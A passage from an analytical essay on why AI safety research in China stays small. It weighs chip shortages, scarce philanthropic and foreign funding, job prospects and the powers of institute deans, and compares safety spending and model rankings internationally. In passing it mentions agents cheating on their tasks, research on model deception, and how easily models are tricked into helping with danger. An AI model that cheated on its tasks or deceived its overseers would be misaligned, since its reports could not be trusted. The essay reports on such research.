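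There is probably some truth in this, especially for evaluations that need thousands of long runs by an agent. But those making the argument want the restrictions lifted, and the request Graylin heard most often was to take companies off American blacklists. The argument also explains the amount of safety research better than it explains the share of chips used for it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 3% of them, or 300, for safety. With 20,000 chips and the same priorities, it would use 600 for safety and 19,400 for everything else. It could do more testing, but it would also have a more powerful model to test.

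University researchers need much less. *Nuclear Deployed* involved no model training, and the Fudan-linked laboratory used models that anyone can download. China is unusually well placed for this work because many of its best models are open-weight. A doctoral student at AIR can study a strong Chinese model's internal calculations directly, which outsiders can't do with Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading systems.

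A shortage of chips limits experiments that involve training large models, and a professor needs a company or a state laboratory as a partner to run them. But the shortage can't explain why so few people at AIR seem to be doing experiments that need little computing power.

### Few donors

In the United States and Britain, charitable foundations paid for much of the early research on AI risk, before companies or governments took an interest. China has no real equivalent. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

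Chinese charitable organisations received an estimated 151 billion yuan in gifts in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, according to Tsinghua's philanthropy institute and a data company. The amount that went to AI safety is unknown because the figures don't list it separately.

If a safety paper costs 300,000 yuan in salaries and computing, the whole field, at 57 papers a month, costs about 205 million yuan a year, or 1.4% of what donors gave to research. The cost per paper is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. Even so, a few rich donors could probably double the field.

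Companies made 77% of charitable donations in China in 2023 and individuals made 22%, so charity is only a partial alternative to company money. A foundation tied to a phone maker may give researchers wide latitude in choosing topics, as Xiaomi's apparently did with AIR, but it is unlikely to look for reasons to slow AI down.

Foreign donors face legal obstacles. A foreign non-profit may fund work in China only if it registers an office there or files each temporary project through a Chinese partner, whose bank account the money must pass through. A Californian foundation that wanted to give a young researcher in Beijing a year's salary would need an institution willing to take responsibility for the project, and that institution might reasonably worry about how foreign money for work on "AI security" would look.

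These rules hurt independent researchers most. Yao and Zhang have less of an excuse, because they work at China's most prestigious university and don't need to set up a charity to hire someone. An institute like theirs would be an ideal partner for a foreign foundation, if both governments tolerated it.

### Where would a safety researcher work?

Corvino also argues that China has few permanent full-time jobs in independent safety research. Students who choose the subject have to look for work in a university, a state laboratory or a company. If each of the 20 university groups on Concordia's list produced two PhD graduates a year, ByteDance's ten posts would be enough for a quarter of one year's graduates, who would also be competing with applicants from abroad.

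A student who makes models reason better can expect offers from every large developer in China, and graduates of the Yao Class have more such choices than almost anyone. This very likely influences what they study, though no survey of doctoral students has measured how much.

The growth in papers suggests that the effect has limits. Researchers wrote 58% more safety papers in ten months, mostly before ByteDance advertised its jobs, so many students and professors must find the subject attractive for its own sake. It probably helps that leading conferences accept safety papers, as ACL did with *Nuclear Deployed* and ICML with *STAIR*, because a paper at ICML helps a student get a job whatever its subject.

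Safety skills may also be more marketable than they look. Someone who can show that an agent cheats on its tasks is useful to a company that wants them done properly. DeepSeek has worked on preventing this kind of cheating, a subject that Wagner and Lindblad covered in October. Students whose work only ever leads to advice against releasing something have the poorest job prospects.

### What a dean can and can't do

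Perhaps Yao and Zhang don't control enough money. Senior Chinese scientists are good at bringing people together. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to years of careful positioning by a few of them, beginning with concerns about AI safety in the late 2010s. Raising money is harder, because government agencies choose which grants to award and companies choose which joint projects to support. If a dean took a third of ByteDance's money for DAPO and spent it on studying deception, he would soon lose ByteDance as a partner.

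Without a new grant, a dean can still use his influence over posts and doctoral places, and recommend AI safety to brilliant students who haven't chosen a subject. Yao has been guiding such students for two decades, and few ministries would refuse to hear a proposal with his name on it. Zhang has had less power over AIR since 2025, though he was still its dean when the first three IDAIS statements came out.

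A dean's limited powers therefore explain why neither man has moved a third of his institutes' spending, but not why AIR hasn't advertised a single post. Zhang Hongjiang has less of an excuse than either man, because he is a partner in a venture capital firm and could invest in companies that test AI systems.

### Does anyone spend a third?

No leading developer, in China or elsewhere, appears to publish the share of its research budget that goes to safety. To do so, a developer would first have to decide what counts as safety, which the Beijing signatories did not define.

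OpenAI came closest to a public commitment in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control systems more intelligent than people. That was less than a third even at the time, and the share would have shrunk as the company acquired more chips. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Zhou Bowen's 2024 estimate of 1% was for the whole world, including the West.

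Comparisons of results are easier to find. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers gave companies credit for interpretability research and plans to deal with loss of control, but judged that none of this would contain a sufficiently capable system. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral didn't answer the institute's questions.

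American models score better on average in Concordia's tests, mostly because of OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Cognitive Revolution points out. The other American developers' models score much like the Chinese ones. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI gets a similar order when he ranks models by how hard they are to trick into helping with something dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are the hardest, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. His ranking concerns misuse, so it is weak evidence of which models would obey an order to stop.

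Russell and Bengio, who founded the dialogues with Yao and Zhang, each have an organisation that exists to study safety. Russell has his group at Berkeley, and Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Both organisations far exceed one third. It would be unfair to expect the same of AIR and IIIS, because they are more like university departments than like Russell's group, and Berkeley's computer science department surely doesn't reach one third.

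Yao and Zhang lack a smaller organisation of that kind beside their larger ones, with its own staff and funding. The Qingzhi hub might become one. Bengio raised $30 million from foundations that had cared about AI safety for years, but a hub at Tsinghua will have to persuade a ministry, a city or a company like ByteDance to fund it.
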